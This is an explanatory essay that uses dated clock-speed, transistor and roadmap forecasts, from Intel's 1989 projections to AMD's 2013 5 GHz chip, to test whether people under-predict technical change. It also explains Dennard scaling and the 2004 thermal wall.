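# Do hardware milestones such as the 5 GHz processor show that people under-predict technical change?

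## The claim, and what would count as under-prediction

Technological forecasting tries to predict what machines will be able to do by a given date, or when they will reach a given level. People have long disputed whether such forecasts tend to err in one direction, and they often cite hardware as evidence. Processors that run at 5 gigahertz are now ordinary products. The argument is that someone who heard of one ten years before it went on sale would have thought it impossible, so today's forecasts are probably too cautious as well. If that is right, the record should be full of under-predictions, which are forecasts that were too low or too late for the progress that followed. An over-prediction is a forecast that was too high or too early.

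### Processors, clock speed and Moore's law

A processor is the chip that carries out a computer's instructions. It consists of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. In the type that processors have used since about 1970, a voltage on a terminal called the gate lets current flow through a channel in the silicon. Without that voltage, only a small leakage current flows. Billions of these switches together add numbers, compare them and store the results, and a clock circuit keeps them in step with regular pulses. Clock speed is the number of these pulses, or cycles, per second, measured in megahertz (MHz, millions) or gigahertz (GHz, billions). At 5 GHz, a cycle lasts a fifth of a billionth of a second.

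Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, not its clock speed. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, plotted the number of components on chips since 1959 and saw roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. He extended the line from about 64 components in 1965 to about 65,000 in 1975, a doubling every year, and the industry reached that number. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. People now use the name loosely for any steady exponential improvement. For decades smaller circuits also allowed faster clocks, so the two trends are easy to confuse.

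Clock speed is only one factor in how fast a computer runs. In *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, Allan, Edenfeld, Joyner and colleagues (2002) give processing power as clock frequency multiplied by the number of instructions completed per cycle, so a chip can also gain by doing more in each cycle. On Intel's own performance index in the 1990s, a 60 MHz Pentium scored 510, while an older 486-series chip at 100 MHz scored 435. Intel had created the index because its research showed that many buyers mistook megahertz for performance. Chips have since gained extra cores, which are complete processors side by side, and these speed up work that a program can divide among them.

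Raising the clock speed may not make a processor any faster unless the designer first shortens the longest step in the chip's work. Zhislina, an Intel engineer, explains why in PC Gamer's *Intel explains why we don't have 10GHz processors by now*. At 2 GHz, a cycle lasts 500 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). If the longest step needs all of that time, halving the cycle to 250 picoseconds makes the step take two cycles. It still takes 500 picoseconds, but the chip produces more heat and is harder to design.

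The choice of measure matters when scoring forecasts, because different measures of "the computer" grew at very different rates. Agner (2015), in *Moores law hits the roof*, puts the growth since the first personal computers of the early 1980s at about a thousandfold for clock speed, ten thousandfold for memory and more than a hundred thousandfold for hard disks, or roughly 10, 13 and 17 doublings. Someone who can pick the measure afterwards can make almost any forecast look correct. In the forum thread *10GHz Processors By 2011*, one poster argued that Intel had practically kept a promise of 10 GHz with a four-core chip at 2.4 GHz, since four times 2.4 is nearly ten (the poster calculated 9.2, but the correct figure is 9.6). The chip may well have done as much work as anyone had hoped for, but adding up the speeds of its cores does not test a forecast about clock speed.

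### The argument, premise by premise

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that most long-range forecasts "dramatically underestimate the power of future technology". In his account, an exponential curve looks like a straight line over a short stretch, so people get used to the current pace and add the same amount of progress for every future year when they should be multiplying. For example, if a quantity doubles every year and stands at 1 today, it gained 0.5 in the past year. Someone who adds 0.5 a year expects 6 after ten years, but doubling gives 1,024. In a talk that Fortune reported, Kurzweil said it was remarkable how scientists miss this basic trend.

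Applied to the processor, the argument needs three premises:

1. People at the time expected less than what happened.
2. The processor is a typical case of fast-moving technology.
3. Forecasters are making the same error now.

If all three hold, it is reasonable to raise today's forecasts. But each can fail while the other two stand.

The claim about past expectations has some respectable support. TCS Daily (2005) quotes the economist Robert Fogel recalling what Simon Kuznets taught in his course on growth. Economists in 1850 wrote that the progress of the past decade could not possibly continue, and economists at the end of the century wrote the same of the past fifty years. Kuznets thought science fiction writers had come closest, and even they were too pessimistic. This is a recollection of a lecture and includes no figures. For processors, there is also evidence of high expectations.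 *The Inexorable March*, a January 1995 editorial in the trade newsletter Microprocessor Report, described handheld computers with ten times the computing power, storage and bandwidth as "a reality you can count on". It also criticized a prevalent "shortsighted view", so other people did expect less. In the era of the 1.5 GHz Pentium 4, Intel itself was promising 10 GHz processors, according to AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*. A 5 GHz chip can therefore exceed what a layman expected and fall short of what an engineer expected, in which case only the layman under-predicted.

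Even if everyone did expect too little of processors, chips might be an unusual case. A contributor to *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, on the discussion site LessWrong, notes that the fastest military and passenger aircraft, the Blackbird and the Concorde, date from some four decades before the time of writing and have since left service, and that the speed record for crewed aircraft dates from 1976. Outside integrated circuits, displays and digital communication, the contributor could think of few technologies that had grown exponentially by any meaningful measure. Forecasters call the group of cases they generalise from a reference class, and *Model Combination and Adjustment*, a LessWrong essay on forecasting methods, describes the problems that arise when each side in a dispute insists on its own. Someone who generalises from chips will expect forecasts to be too low, while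 someone who generalises from aircraft will expect them to be too high. The essay recommends using several classes and weighting them by relevance, which at least prevents a single vivid example from determining the answer.

Old hardware provides the least evidence about the premise concerning today's forecasters. Kurzweil thinks the error persists because it comes from human nature. That may be true of untrained intuition. But Moore's law has been common knowledge for decades, and a forecaster who knows it can draw an exponential curve as easily as a straight line. They can also draw the curve too steeply or extend it past the point where growth slows. To find out which of these forecasters do now, we have to examine their current forecasts.

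### Four meanings of "predicted"

"Nobody predicted this" can mean at least four things, and much of the argument's appeal comes from sliding between them.

The claim may refer to a layman's sense of what is plausible, which is what the phrase "would have seemed impossible" describes, but that leaves nothing to check. In the comments under *Model Combination and Adjustment*, two software developers who lived through the end of rapid clock-speed growth in the 2000s disagree about what developers had expected. One saw no general expectation in the trade that growth would stop until it did. The other says it was obvious in their circles that speeds would stop rising somewhere in the single-digit gigahertz. Both were writing years later, so knowing the outcome may have coloured their memory of what people expected (hindsight bias).

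It may also mean that no forecast exists. If nobody in 1960 wrote down a clock speed for 2015, there is no prediction from that year that was too low. People may have expected a low speed, expected a high one, or not thought about it.

An expert's recorded estimate is different because it has a quantity, a value and a date. eWeek's *Don't Sell Tech Growth Short* revisits a projection from a 1995 talk that by 2005 a device that moved 610,000 bits a second would cost $240. The columnist in fact had a connection four times as fast, through a device that came free with the service. This is the strongest form of the argument because it gives the original number. But one person still chose which old numbers to cite, so the argument is open to a selection effect.

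The remaining sense is the roadmap target, a figure that an industry sets so that its suppliers can coordinate. Targets also have numbers and dates, but it is less clear what they express. The OTexts textbook chapter *Forecasting, planning and goals* defines a forecast as a statement about the future that is as accurate as the information allows and a goal as what one would like to happen, and says that businesses often confuse the two. The chip industry's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), or ITRS, shows how hard they are to separate in practice. It was written by 839 experts from five regions, looked 15 years ahead, and calls its figures "targets" in one place and "current best estimates" in another. It marks in red the values for which no one knew a manufacturable solution, and says it would be a serious mistake to read every number as "on the road to sure implementation".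 The industry expected to reach some of the red values, perhaps late, and never to reach others.

The roadmap's headline figures were also pushed upwards. According to the roadmap, they rest partly on an economic strategy of keeping up the historical rate of improvement, which was meant to balance the specialist groups' tendency to be conservative. Andrew Kahng, a contributor, listed "Requirement" against "Prediction" among the roadmap's tensions when he presented it (Kahng, 2002). Years later, a researcher who had studied the roadmaps asked people in the industry whether a sharp downward revision showed that earlier predictions had failed or only that the targets had been ambitious. Robert Dennard, who led the 1974 work on how transistors improve as they shrink, replied, "I cannot comment on wishful thinking vs hard facts." His reply appears in the comments under *Model Combination and Adjustment*.

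Only recorded estimates and roadmap targets give us a number to score. If targets tend to be set above what people expect, falling short of one is weaker evidence of over-prediction than falling equally short of someone's best guess, and beating one is stronger evidence of under-prediction. We also have to score each target by its own definitions. In the ITRS, "production" begins when two companies have each reached 10,000 parts a month, so we should compare its targets with the leading edge of the industry, not with the average desktop computer.

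### Measuring the miss

For quantities that grow by multiplication, the natural unit of error is the doubling. The signed error of a forecast is

signed error = log₂(outcome ÷ forecast)

which is the number of doublings by which the outcome beat the forecast. A positive value means under-prediction and a negative value over-prediction. To take an invented case, a forecaster says that processors will run at 2 GHz in ten years' time, and they run at 8 GHz. The ratio is 4 and the error is +2. Had they run at 1 GHz, the ratio would be one half and the error −1. Logarithms put misses in the two directions on the same footing: a forecast of half the true value and a forecast of twice the true value are both one doubling out, whereas in percentages one is 50 percent too low and the other 100 percent too high.

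For costs, a lower number means progress, so the ratio becomes forecast ÷ outcome. A forecast of $100 for something that ends up costing $25 has an error of +2. The eWeek projection has an error of +2 on speed. It has no finite error on price, because the device was free and the ratio would require dividing by zero. The columnist noticed this problem and asked what number to use.

Other forecasts fix a level and predict when the technology will reach it. For these, the timing error is the year the technology actually reached the level minus the predicted year. If a forecaster expects a milestone in 2010 and it arrives in 2014, the timing error is +4 years. A positive timing error means over-prediction, the reverse of the signed error, because the technology arrived later than expected. A milestone that has not arrived has no final timing error, only a minimum that rises every year. In the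 comments on AnandTech's *Hitting switches*, an old article on 10 GHz processors, one reader said in 2012 that the chips were seven years overdue, and another was still checking on them in 2020.

Neither number means much without the forecast horizon, the time between making the forecast and the date it is about. An error of +2 over ten years means the technology outgrew the forecast by about 15 percent a year; over two years, it means the technology outgrew it by a factor of two each year. The horizon can even change the direction of the error. In a hypothetical case, processors run at 10 MHz, and a cautious forecaster who expects speed to double every five years predicts 320 MHz in 25 years. Fifteen years later, processors have reached 1 GHz, and a second forecaster extrapolates that pace and predicts 20 GHz in ten years. The chip that then arrives runs at 5 GHz. For the same chip, the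 signed error is about +4 for the forecast made 25 years earlier and −2 for the one made ten years earlier. A reader of *Hitting switches* described the second kind of miss in 2015, complaining that the only processor anywhere near 10 GHz was a 5 GHz one from AMD.

Supporters often make the claim depend on the time horizon. Kurzweil writes that people overestimate what is possible in the short term, because they leave out necessary details, and underestimate what is possible in the long term, because they ignore exponential growth. The eWeek columnist credits Bill Gates with a similar saying, in which the short term is one year. This version of the claim is testable only if its supporters say beforehand where the short term ends. Otherwise they can call any over-prediction short-term and any under-prediction long-term.

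Several kinds of evidence bear on the premises. Chip companies and industry bodies published dated forecasts for clock speed, transistors, memory and disks, which can be compared with the products that followed. Other evidence includes famous wrong predictions and experiments in which psychologists asked volunteers to continue a growing series. Researchers have also scored whole collections of old forecasts, including both hits and misses, and run back-tests, in which they apply a forecasting rule to past data as if the later data were unknown. The closest evidence on the premise about the present comes from recent forecasts of artificial intelligence, including some whose target dates have passed.

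## Clock-speed forecasts from 1989 to 2011 and what was built

The oldest dated forecast of clock speed best supports the argument that people under-predict technical change. In 1989 a team of Intel designers who had built the 486 processor predicted in *IEEE Spectrum* that processors would run at 150 MHz in 1996 and 250 MHz in 2000. Albert Yu, then head of Intel's microprocessor products, compared these figures with reality in *The Future of Microprocessors* in December 1996. Intel's Pentium Pro ran at 200 MHz by then, so the signed error for 1996 was +0.4 doublings. In 2000 the Pentium 4 ran at 1,500 MHz, six times the forecast, which is an error of +2.6 doublings.

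The designers had expected clock speed to grow by about 14 percent a year between 1996 and 2000, but it grew by about 65 percent a year. They correctly forecast that Intel would be making chips with circuit lines 0.35 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) wide in 1996. Although they were experts, they underestimated what their own field would invent. Yu attributes the extra speed to new circuit techniques and new ways of organising the processor, which got higher frequencies out of the silicon the designers had foreseen.

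On other points the same team expected too much. They forecast 8 million transistors for 1996, but the Pentium Pro had about 6 million (−0.4). For 2000 they forecast 50 million, but the Pentium 4 had 42 million (−0.3). They also thought the processor of 2000 would contain several general-purpose processors working in parallel, which Intel's PC chips did not have until 2005. Their performance forecast was again far too low. They expected 100 million instructions per second (MIPS) in 1996, and the Pentium Pro reached 400 (+2.0). The largest miss in Yu's article concerns sales. While Intel was designing the original Pentium, it expected to sell about three million of them in 1995, but the industry's figures for that year were close to 60 million (+4.3).

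### What Intel forecast in 1996

In his own table, Yu forecast 900 MHz for 2000 and 4,000 MHz for 2006, although in his text he wrote about 700 MHz for 2000. His forecast for 2000 was too low by 0.7 doublings using the table's figure, or 1.1 using the text's. His forecast for 2006 was only 0.1 doublings too high, since Intel's PC chips had topped out at 3.8 GHz.

That accuracy was partly luck. Constant growth between his figures for 2000 and 2006 implies 2.4 GHz at the start of 2004. Intel (2004) announced a 3.4 GHz Pentium 4 that February, so the forecast was then half a doubling too low. It was accurate two years later because clock speeds had stopped rising while his forecast kept rising.

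In *Comdex Fall 1996*, a speech at a computer trade show, Intel's chief executive Andrew Grove (1996) described a processor of 2011 with a clock speed of 10 GHz, 1 billion transistors and a performance of 100,000 MIPS. Together with Yu's 4 GHz for 2006, this implies that clock speeds would grow about 20 percent a year between 2006 and 2011. No PC chip reached 5 GHz by 2011, so Grove's figure was more than twice the clock speed of the fastest PC chip.

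Grove's transistor forecast was much more accurate. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2011), a chapter of the industry's roadmap, describes the model chips that its planners used from 2007 onwards. The 2007 server chip had four cores of 50 million transistors each and 16 megabytes of on-chip memory. At nine bits to the byte and six transistors to the bit, the memory adds about 900 million transistors, for a total of 1.1 billion four years before Grove's date. The desktop chip had about 390 million transistors in 2007, and this number doubles with each generation of manufacturing. At two to three years per generation, it reaches between 1 and 1.5 billion in 2011. These are planning numbers, not a count from any one product, but they suggest that Grove was about right or slightly low.

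The MIPS figure is harder to score. Grove counted in units of the VAX, a late-1970s computer that ran at about 1 MIPS, and he did not mention multiple cores. If the scores of separate cores can be added, a four-core 4 GHz chip needs 6.25 MIPS per megahertz from each core to reach 100,000 MIPS. The Pentium Pro delivered 2. Fifteen years of better design could well have tripled that, so 100,000 MIPS may have been achievable on programs that keep all four cores busy. A program that runs on one core would get only a quarter of that.

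### Forecasts from the boom years

Clock speed grew so fast in the late 1990s that the next forecasts started from a higher base and, in some cases, assumed growth would continue at that pace. In facts it supplied to AnandTech in 2000, Intel promised 10 GHz processors for 2005, with 400 million transistors and running on less than 1 volt. Grove had forecast 10 GHz for 2011, so Intel had brought it forward by six years. The fastest Pentium 4 in 2005 ran at 3.8 GHz, so the error was −1.4.

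The industry roadmap moved in the same direction. Jack Robertson (2001) reported in *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* that the 1999 edition had clock speed rising from 2.1 GHz in 2001 to 3.5 GHz in 2004 and 4.15 GHz in 2005. The 2004 and 2005 figures were within about a tenth of a doubling of the speeds reached. The 2001 edition raised the 2005 figure by a quarter, to 5.2 GHz, three years before clock speeds stalled. Its clock table, which Kahng (2002) reproduces in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, also gives 4.0 GHz for 2004, 11.5 GHz for 2010, 19.3 GHz for 2013 and 28.8 GHz for 2016.

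The forecasters had reason to think they had been too cautious. In *The Increase in Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing* (New York Times, February 2002), John Markoff reported that gate length, the distance current crosses inside a transistor, had shrunk faster than forecast. The 1999 roadmap had expected nothing shorter than 140 nanometres (billionths of a metre) by then, but the most advanced chips had reached 90. Peter Zeitzoff, who helped write the roadmap, told Markoff that there had been a significant acceleration and added, "I think we're charting reality here."

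Markoff wrote that chip speeds were doubling more often than every 18 months, but the Pentium 4's speed was rising more slowly than that. It had gone from 1.5 GHz in late 2000 to 2.2 GHz in February 2002, and at that rate it would take more than two years to double. Markoff's main example was part of a processor that Intel had run at 10 GHz in the laboratory. In the Pentium 4, the corresponding part ran at 4.4 GHz, twice the speed of the rest of the chip. By the same ratio, the laboratory result suggested a 5 GHz processor.

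### The errors side by side

| Forecaster and date | Target year | Years ahead | Forecast | Fastest clock reached | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 1989 | 1996 | 7 | 150 MHz | 200 MHz | +0.4 |
| Intel, 1989 | 2000 | 11 | 250 MHz | 1,500 MHz | +2.6 |
| Intel, December 1996 | 2000 | 4 | 900 MHz | 1,500 MHz | +0.7 |
| Intel, December 1996 | 2006 | 10 | 4.0 GHz | 3.8 GHz | −0.1 |
| Intel, November 1996 | 2011 | 15 | 10 GHz | under 5 GHz | below −1.0 |
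| Roadmap, 1999 | 2005 | 6 | 4.15 GHz | 3.8 GHz | −0.1 |
| Intel, 2000 | 2005 | 5 | 10 GHz | 3.8 GHz | −1.4 |
| Roadmap, 2001 | 2005 | 4 | 5.2 GHz | 3.8 GHz | −0.4 |
| Roadmap, 2001 | 2010 | 9 | 11.5 GHz | under 5 GHz | below −1.2 |
| Roadmap, 2001 | 2013 | 12 | 19.3 GHz | 5.0 GHz | −2.0 |
| Roadmap, 2001 | 2016 | 15 | 28.8 GHz | 5.0 to 5.5 GHz | about −2.5 |

The outcomes are for PC chips, except the upper figure for 2016, which is for an IBM mainframe. An AnandTech reader cited the mainframe in February 2016 as an example of a faster processor.

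Every forecast for a year up to 2000 was too low, and every forecast for 2005 or later was too high. The direction of the error depended on the year being forecast, not on who made the forecast or when. Yu, for example, was too low and slightly too high in the same table. The eleven rows are therefore not independent tests. They largely reflect two surprises, a burst of growth in the late 1990s and a halt in 2004, and each pushed the errors of all the forecasts that spanned it in the same direction. Counting rows to decide whether people under-predict therefore gives an answer that depends on how many forecasts happened to fall on each side of 2004.

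The "on-chip local clock" in the roadmap's table must mean the main clock, because the table starts at 1.7 GHz for 2001, when the double-speed parts of the Pentium 4 were already running much faster. Counting those parts could change the roadmap's scores.

Kahng's slides also contain a more cautious scenario that the planners made in 2000, "without innovation", in which clock speed doubles every four years until 2005 and every six years after that. Its forecast of 3.4 GHz for 2005 was slightly too low, but it was too optimistic after about 2008. It gives 9.6 GHz for 2014, nearly twice the speed that a PC chip had reached in 2013.

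### When 5 GHz arrived

On 11 June 2013 AMD (2013), Intel's main rival in PC processors, announced the eight-core FX-9590 as "the world's first commercially available 5 GHz CPU processor". Its maximum speed is 5 GHz in turbo mode, which raises the clock when load and temperature allow. The next day *AMD announces its first 5GHz CPU* (2013), on the technology site bit-tech, corrected the claim. It reported that the chip runs slower than 5 GHz when all eight cores are fully busy or when it gets too hot, and that its normal speed was 4.7 GHz, a figure AMD had yet to confirm. It also listed two earlier IBM processors, the POWER6 server chip, which it dated to 2007, at 5 GHz and the z196 mainframe processor of 2010 at 5.2 GHz. AMD's chip was the first at 5 GHz to use x86, the instruction set of ordinary PCs.

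In the 2001 roadmap, clock speed passes 5 GHz in about 2005, which was about eight years too early for PCs and about two years too early for servers. A line of constant growth between Yu's and Grove's 1996 forecasts crosses 5 GHz in 2007, about six years too early for PCs.

In 2003, ten years before AMD announced its 5 GHz processor, PCs already ran at 3.2 GHz. A 5 GHz chip would have been about 1.6 times as fast as the best one on sale, and speeds had risen almost fiftyfold over the previous decade. Intel had promised 10 GHz within two years. Anyone who followed computers in 2003 would probably have found 5 GHz plausible for 2013 and been surprised that it took so long.

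Dating the milestone later, to when 5 GHz became common in PCs, does not help the argument, because it moves the starting point past 2003, to a time when 5 GHz was either the roadmap's near-term target or a speed IBM was already selling. An earlier starting point supports the argument better. In 1993 the Pentium ran at 66 MHz, and 5 GHz is 76 times as fast, or more than six doublings. Someone in 1993 may well have thought a 5 GHz chip impossible, but it took twenty years, not ten, to arrive in PCs. Even the 1989 under-prediction needs care as an analogy, because the team failed to predict 1.5 GHz for 2000 and gave no figure for any later year.

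### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Heat ended the growth. Each time a transistor switches, it charges or discharges a small amount of capacitance, meaning the capacity of its gate and wiring to hold electric charge. The power this takes is called dynamic power:

dynamic power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Doubling a processor's clock frequency doubles its power use, while halving its voltage cuts power use to a quarter. Between the Pentium of 1993 and the Pentium 4 of 2000, clock frequency rose about 23-fold and voltage fell from 5 volts to 1.7. The lower voltage alone cut power use by a factor of nearly nine, which offset a large part of the increase from the faster clock.

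In 1974, Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out how this could go on, through what is now called Dennard scaling. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former size and reduce the voltage to 0.7 as well. The gate's area falls to 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7) and its insulation thins to 0.7 of its former thickness, so its capacitance falls to 0.49 ÷ 0.7 = 0.7. The transistor also switches in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run 1.43 times as fast. Power per transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 = 0.49 of its former level. Since each transistor also takes up 0.49 of the area, power per square millimetre does not change. A chip of the same size can therefore hold twice as many transistors, running over 40 percent faster, and give off the same heat.

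The industry never followed the rule exactly. According to ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), designers had been lowering voltage by a factor of 0.85 per generation in place of 0.7, while doubling the clock in place of the 1.4 that the rule allows. The same arithmetic shows the cost:

| Change per generation | Capacitance | Voltage | Clock | Power per transistor | Power per area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
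| Dennard scaling | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 1.43 | × 0.49 | × 1.0 |
| Past industry practice | × 0.7 | × 0.85 | × 2 | × 1.0 | × 2.1 |
| Voltage stuck, clock rising | × 0.7 | × 1 | × 1.43 | × 1.0 | × 2.0 |
| Voltage stuck, clock stuck | × 0.7 | × 1 | × 1 | × 0.7 | × 1.4 |

By this estimate, heat per area was doubling with each generation, which designers could tolerate only while chips ran cool. The last row shows that once voltage stops falling, a shrunken chip that uses all its transistors as intensively as before gives off over 40 percent more heat per area, even at the same clock speed.

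Leakage, the current that a transistor passes when it is off, stopped the supply voltage from falling. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. It needs a supply voltage well above that threshold to switch quickly, so lowering the supply voltage means lowering the threshold too. As the gate voltage drops below the threshold, the leakage current falls exponentially, at a rate that depends on temperature and hardly at all on the transistor's size. A lower threshold therefore increases leakage, and shrinking the transistor does not prevent this.

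According to the device plans in Kahng's slides, planners wanted to lower the supply voltage of high-performance chips from 1.2 volts to 0.7 between 2001 and 2007, and the threshold voltage from 0.19 volts to 0.05. They expected leakage to rise a hundredfold, or about tenfold for each 0.07 volts cut from the threshold. Their tentative figures for 2016 were a supply of 0.4 volts, leakage a thousand times that of 2001, and a threshold of 0.003 volts, which is so low that a transistor would hardly work as a switch.

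Current also leaked through the gate's insulation. *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall*, The Kurzweil Library's summary of a May 2004 New York Times report, says the insulation was by then only five or six layers of atoms thick in the most critical places. Bernard Meyerson, chief technologist of IBM's chip division, said in the same report, "Classical scaling is dead."

Designers had also raised clock speeds by dividing the processor's work into shorter steps, so that less had to happen in each cycle, but this method was nearing its limit. The 2001 ITRS attributes about half of each doubling in clock speed to shorter steps and the rest to faster transistors. Engineers measure the length of a step against the delay of one simple gate that drives four copies of itself. A cycle had lasted 32 such delays in one generation of chips and 26 in the next. The 2001 ITRS puts the practical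 minimum at 14 to 16, because a processor has to finish certain jobs, such as adding two 64-bit numbers, within one cycle. Regardless of heat, shorter steps could therefore provide less than one more doubling.

### Intel's change of course in 2004

In May 2004 Intel cancelled two processors in development, Tejas for PCs and Jayhawk for servers. MacDailyNews' *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors* (2004) quotes Markoff's New York Times report that the company had acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall". Intel's president, Paul Otellini, told financial analysts, "This is a very hard toggle of our product line." R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* also linked the decision to power consumption and to trouble producing high-frequency chips in the newest manufacturing process.

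Intel's spokesman Bill Kircos gave a different account. He told IT World Canada that Intel cancelled the design because it could bring dual-core chips forward, and that engineering difficulties had nothing to do with it. He told eWeek that Intel would have dual-core chips across its whole range by the end of 2005, so it made little sense to sell customers a design that it would soon replace. This may have been part of the reason, but it became less convincing in October, when Intel also cancelled a 4 GHz version of the existing Pentium 4, which it had planned for the end of 2004 and then postponed to 2005. If Intel could have produced a 4 GHz chip cheaply, it probably would not have given up such a round number. The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* (2004) reports that Intel would stay at 3.8 GHz and add more on-chip memory.

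Wolfgang Gruener, in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, noted that the cancellation ended a 25-year run in which Intel's PC chips had become more than 750 times as fast, from 5 MHz in 1979. That is about nine and a half doublings. Simon London (2004), in *Intel cancels plans for faster Pentium chips*, called the cancellation the end of a 30-year strategy. Observers still expected growth to resume. The Register thought Intel would probably pass 4 GHz in 2006, but Intel did not pass it that year.

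Two slower cores can save power because power depends on the square of the voltage. A slower clock gives each transistor more time to switch, so it can work at a lower voltage. The 2001 ITRS gives an idealised example in which two cores run at half the frequency and half the voltage of one fast core. Each core then uses one eighth of the power (½ × ½ × ½), so the pair uses a quarter for the same total work. Leakage limits how far designers can lower the voltage.

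### Whether the industry saw it coming

Engineers knew about the physical limits for decades. Dennard pointed out in his 1974 paper that the current below the threshold voltage does not scale down with the rest of the transistor. In 1995 he and two colleagues published guidelines for the years up to 2004 and concluded that leakage would remain fairly harmless until then, which proved about right. A year later Yu listed power among the problems "crying out for breakthrough thinking" and wrote that voltage would have to fall far below 1 volt. His forecast of 4 GHz for 2006 depended on that drop. Voltage did not fall as he had hoped, but the clock still came within 5 percent of his figure.

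The 2001 roadmap was more explicit. It stated that clock speed would stop doubling with each generation, and calculated that processors built with existing techniques would exceed the power limits of their packages more than twentyfold by 2016. It also predicted that the number of cores would double with each generation. This is broadly what happened. Yet the roadmap also forecast a clock speed of 28.8 GHz for 2016. Its model assumed that transistors would become about 17 percent faster every year, and that clock speed would rise at the same rate once designers could no longer shorten the steps. The clock table also assumed that designers would solve the power problem described in the text.

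The industry's planners had reason to be confident. Markoff reported in 2002 that chip speeds had gone well beyond limits designers had perceived only a few years before. The industry had overcome several supposed limits, and planners could not tell from the description of a problem whether they would fail to solve it. They foresaw the obstacle but overestimated their chance of getting past it. This differs from the failure Kurzweil describes, because these planners understood exponential growth very well but relied on it too long.

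As late as 2005, the roadmap had clock speed growing at 17 percent a year until 2022, the same rate as transistor speed. The 2007 edition cut this to about 8 percent, citing the recent slowdown and the need to keep a chip's power within an affordable limit. Its new series started at 4.7 GHz in 2007, a year for which the 2001 edition had forecast 6.7 GHz. The 2011 edition cut the growth rate to about 4 percent, but it also measured clock speed differently, so the two rates may not be strictly comparable. According to the 2011 ITRS, manufacturers were by then holding processor power at about 120 watts because of the cost of packaging and cooling. Even the 2007 forecast was too high for PCs. Growth of 8 percent a year from 4.7 GHz gives about 7.5 GHz in 2013, against the 5 GHz of AMD's chip (−0.6).

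The researcher whose question Dennard declined to answer had compared these editions one by one. He was puzzled that the list of reasons for slower clock growth did not include the power limit until 2007, three years after Intel had cancelled Tejas, a decision most reporters attributed to that limit. The way the roadmap was organised may partly explain the delay. The 2001 edition contains a warning about power, but it is in a separate paragraph further down the same page and has no effect on the clock figures.

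### Targets and best estimates

The roadmap's defenders can say that its clock figures were targets for suppliers, not predictions, and that the industry has good reason to set such targets high. If a target is too low, the whole industry has to wait for suppliers to deliver the tools manufacturers need, whereas a target that is too high leads some suppliers to spend money on tools too early. Dennard made a related point in his reply to the researcher, writing that betting against Moore's law had often been a losing game. A company could reasonably plan for 10 GHz while thinking it unlikely, if being unprepared for it would cost more than preparing for it unnecessarily.

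This defence has some force for the distant years, since a reader who took 28.8 GHz as what the planners expected had ignored the roadmap's own warnings. It is weaker for 2005, which was only four years away. It also fits badly with Zeitzoff's remark about charting reality and with Kahng's own comparison of the roadmap to a car whose drivers had "looked mostly in the rear-view mirror". If that description is right, the figures came from extending the past trend, which is a method of prediction whatever the figures were called. One series with one break cannot show whether trends make good forecasts in general, which has to be tested with statistical back-tests.

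The defence does not cover Intel's forecasts. Grove called his figures for 2011 "our best estimates", based on past performance, existing technology and the laws of physics. In 2000 Intel wrote that its processors of 2005 "will run at 10 GHz". These forecasts could be read as advertising, since they appeared in a trade-show speech and a list of facts for journalists, and Intel had an interest in making its customers look forward to faster chips. But Intel's over-prediction was probably sincere, at least for the first few years after 2000, because the company also acted on it. It had a whole design group working on Tejas and had announced a date for the 4 GHz Pentium, and firms do not usually spend years of engineers' time on a figure they regard as mere publicity.

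## Forecasts for transistors, memory, disks and graphics processors

Heat limited clock speed more severely than it limited most other parts of a computer, so clock-speed forecasts may be unusual. Published forecasts of transistor counts, disks, memory and graphics chips provide a check, and some are older than any of the clock-speed forecasts.

### Moore and the panel of 1964

Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, recalls a panel of semiconductor executives at a New York conference in 1964. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments forecast that in about ten years the industry would make 750 million logic gates a year. (A logic gate is a small circuit that performs one elementary operation, such as AND.) Moore thought this number was huge but perceptive. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse expected 250,000 gates on a single wafer, the silicon disc on which many chips are made at once. Moore thought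 this forecast was ridiculous, because his team at Fairchild was then struggling to produce a handful. Lester Hogan of Motorola said a finished wafer would cost $10.

The three forecasts are inconsistent. At 250,000 gates per wafer, 750 million gates need only 3,000 wafers, and at $10 each the industry's entire annual output would cost $30,000 to make. Haggerty's estimate was the furthest off, and it was far too low. The industry achieved what Knowles had foreseen, and Hogan was roughly right per unit of area after inflation. Moore doesn't say how many gates were actually made, so Haggerty's signed error can't be calculated. Intel's forecast of Pentium sales was also much too low. Both forecasters underestimated how much people would buy once the product was cheap.

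Moore's own forecast of 1965, about 65,000 components on a chip by 1975, was much closer, even though he had drawn his line through only a few points. *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995) reports that the most complex chip on the market in 1975 was a memory with about 32,000 components, so his error was −1.0 doublings. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* likewise counts nine doublings in the decade for which he had forecast ten.

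Moore based his next forecast, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), on the causes of past growth. Since 1959, larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines about 32, or 640 together. His annual-doubling rule implied that the number of components had grown about 65,000-fold, which left a factor of about 100 to explain. He attributed it to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly ways of wasting less space. The 1975 memory chip was a charge-coupled device (CCD), which stores data as packets of charge side by side. It left so little unused space that Moore thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four, so he lengthened the doubling time to two years.

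But he did not expect the slowdown to begin for another five years. "I knew too much," Moore wrote later. He knew Intel had larger CCD memories on the way and expected them to keep the annual doubling going. Then engineers found that radiation from a chip's own packaging could erase bits, and that CCDs were especially sensitive to it. Intel never sold the larger chips, and growth slowed at once.

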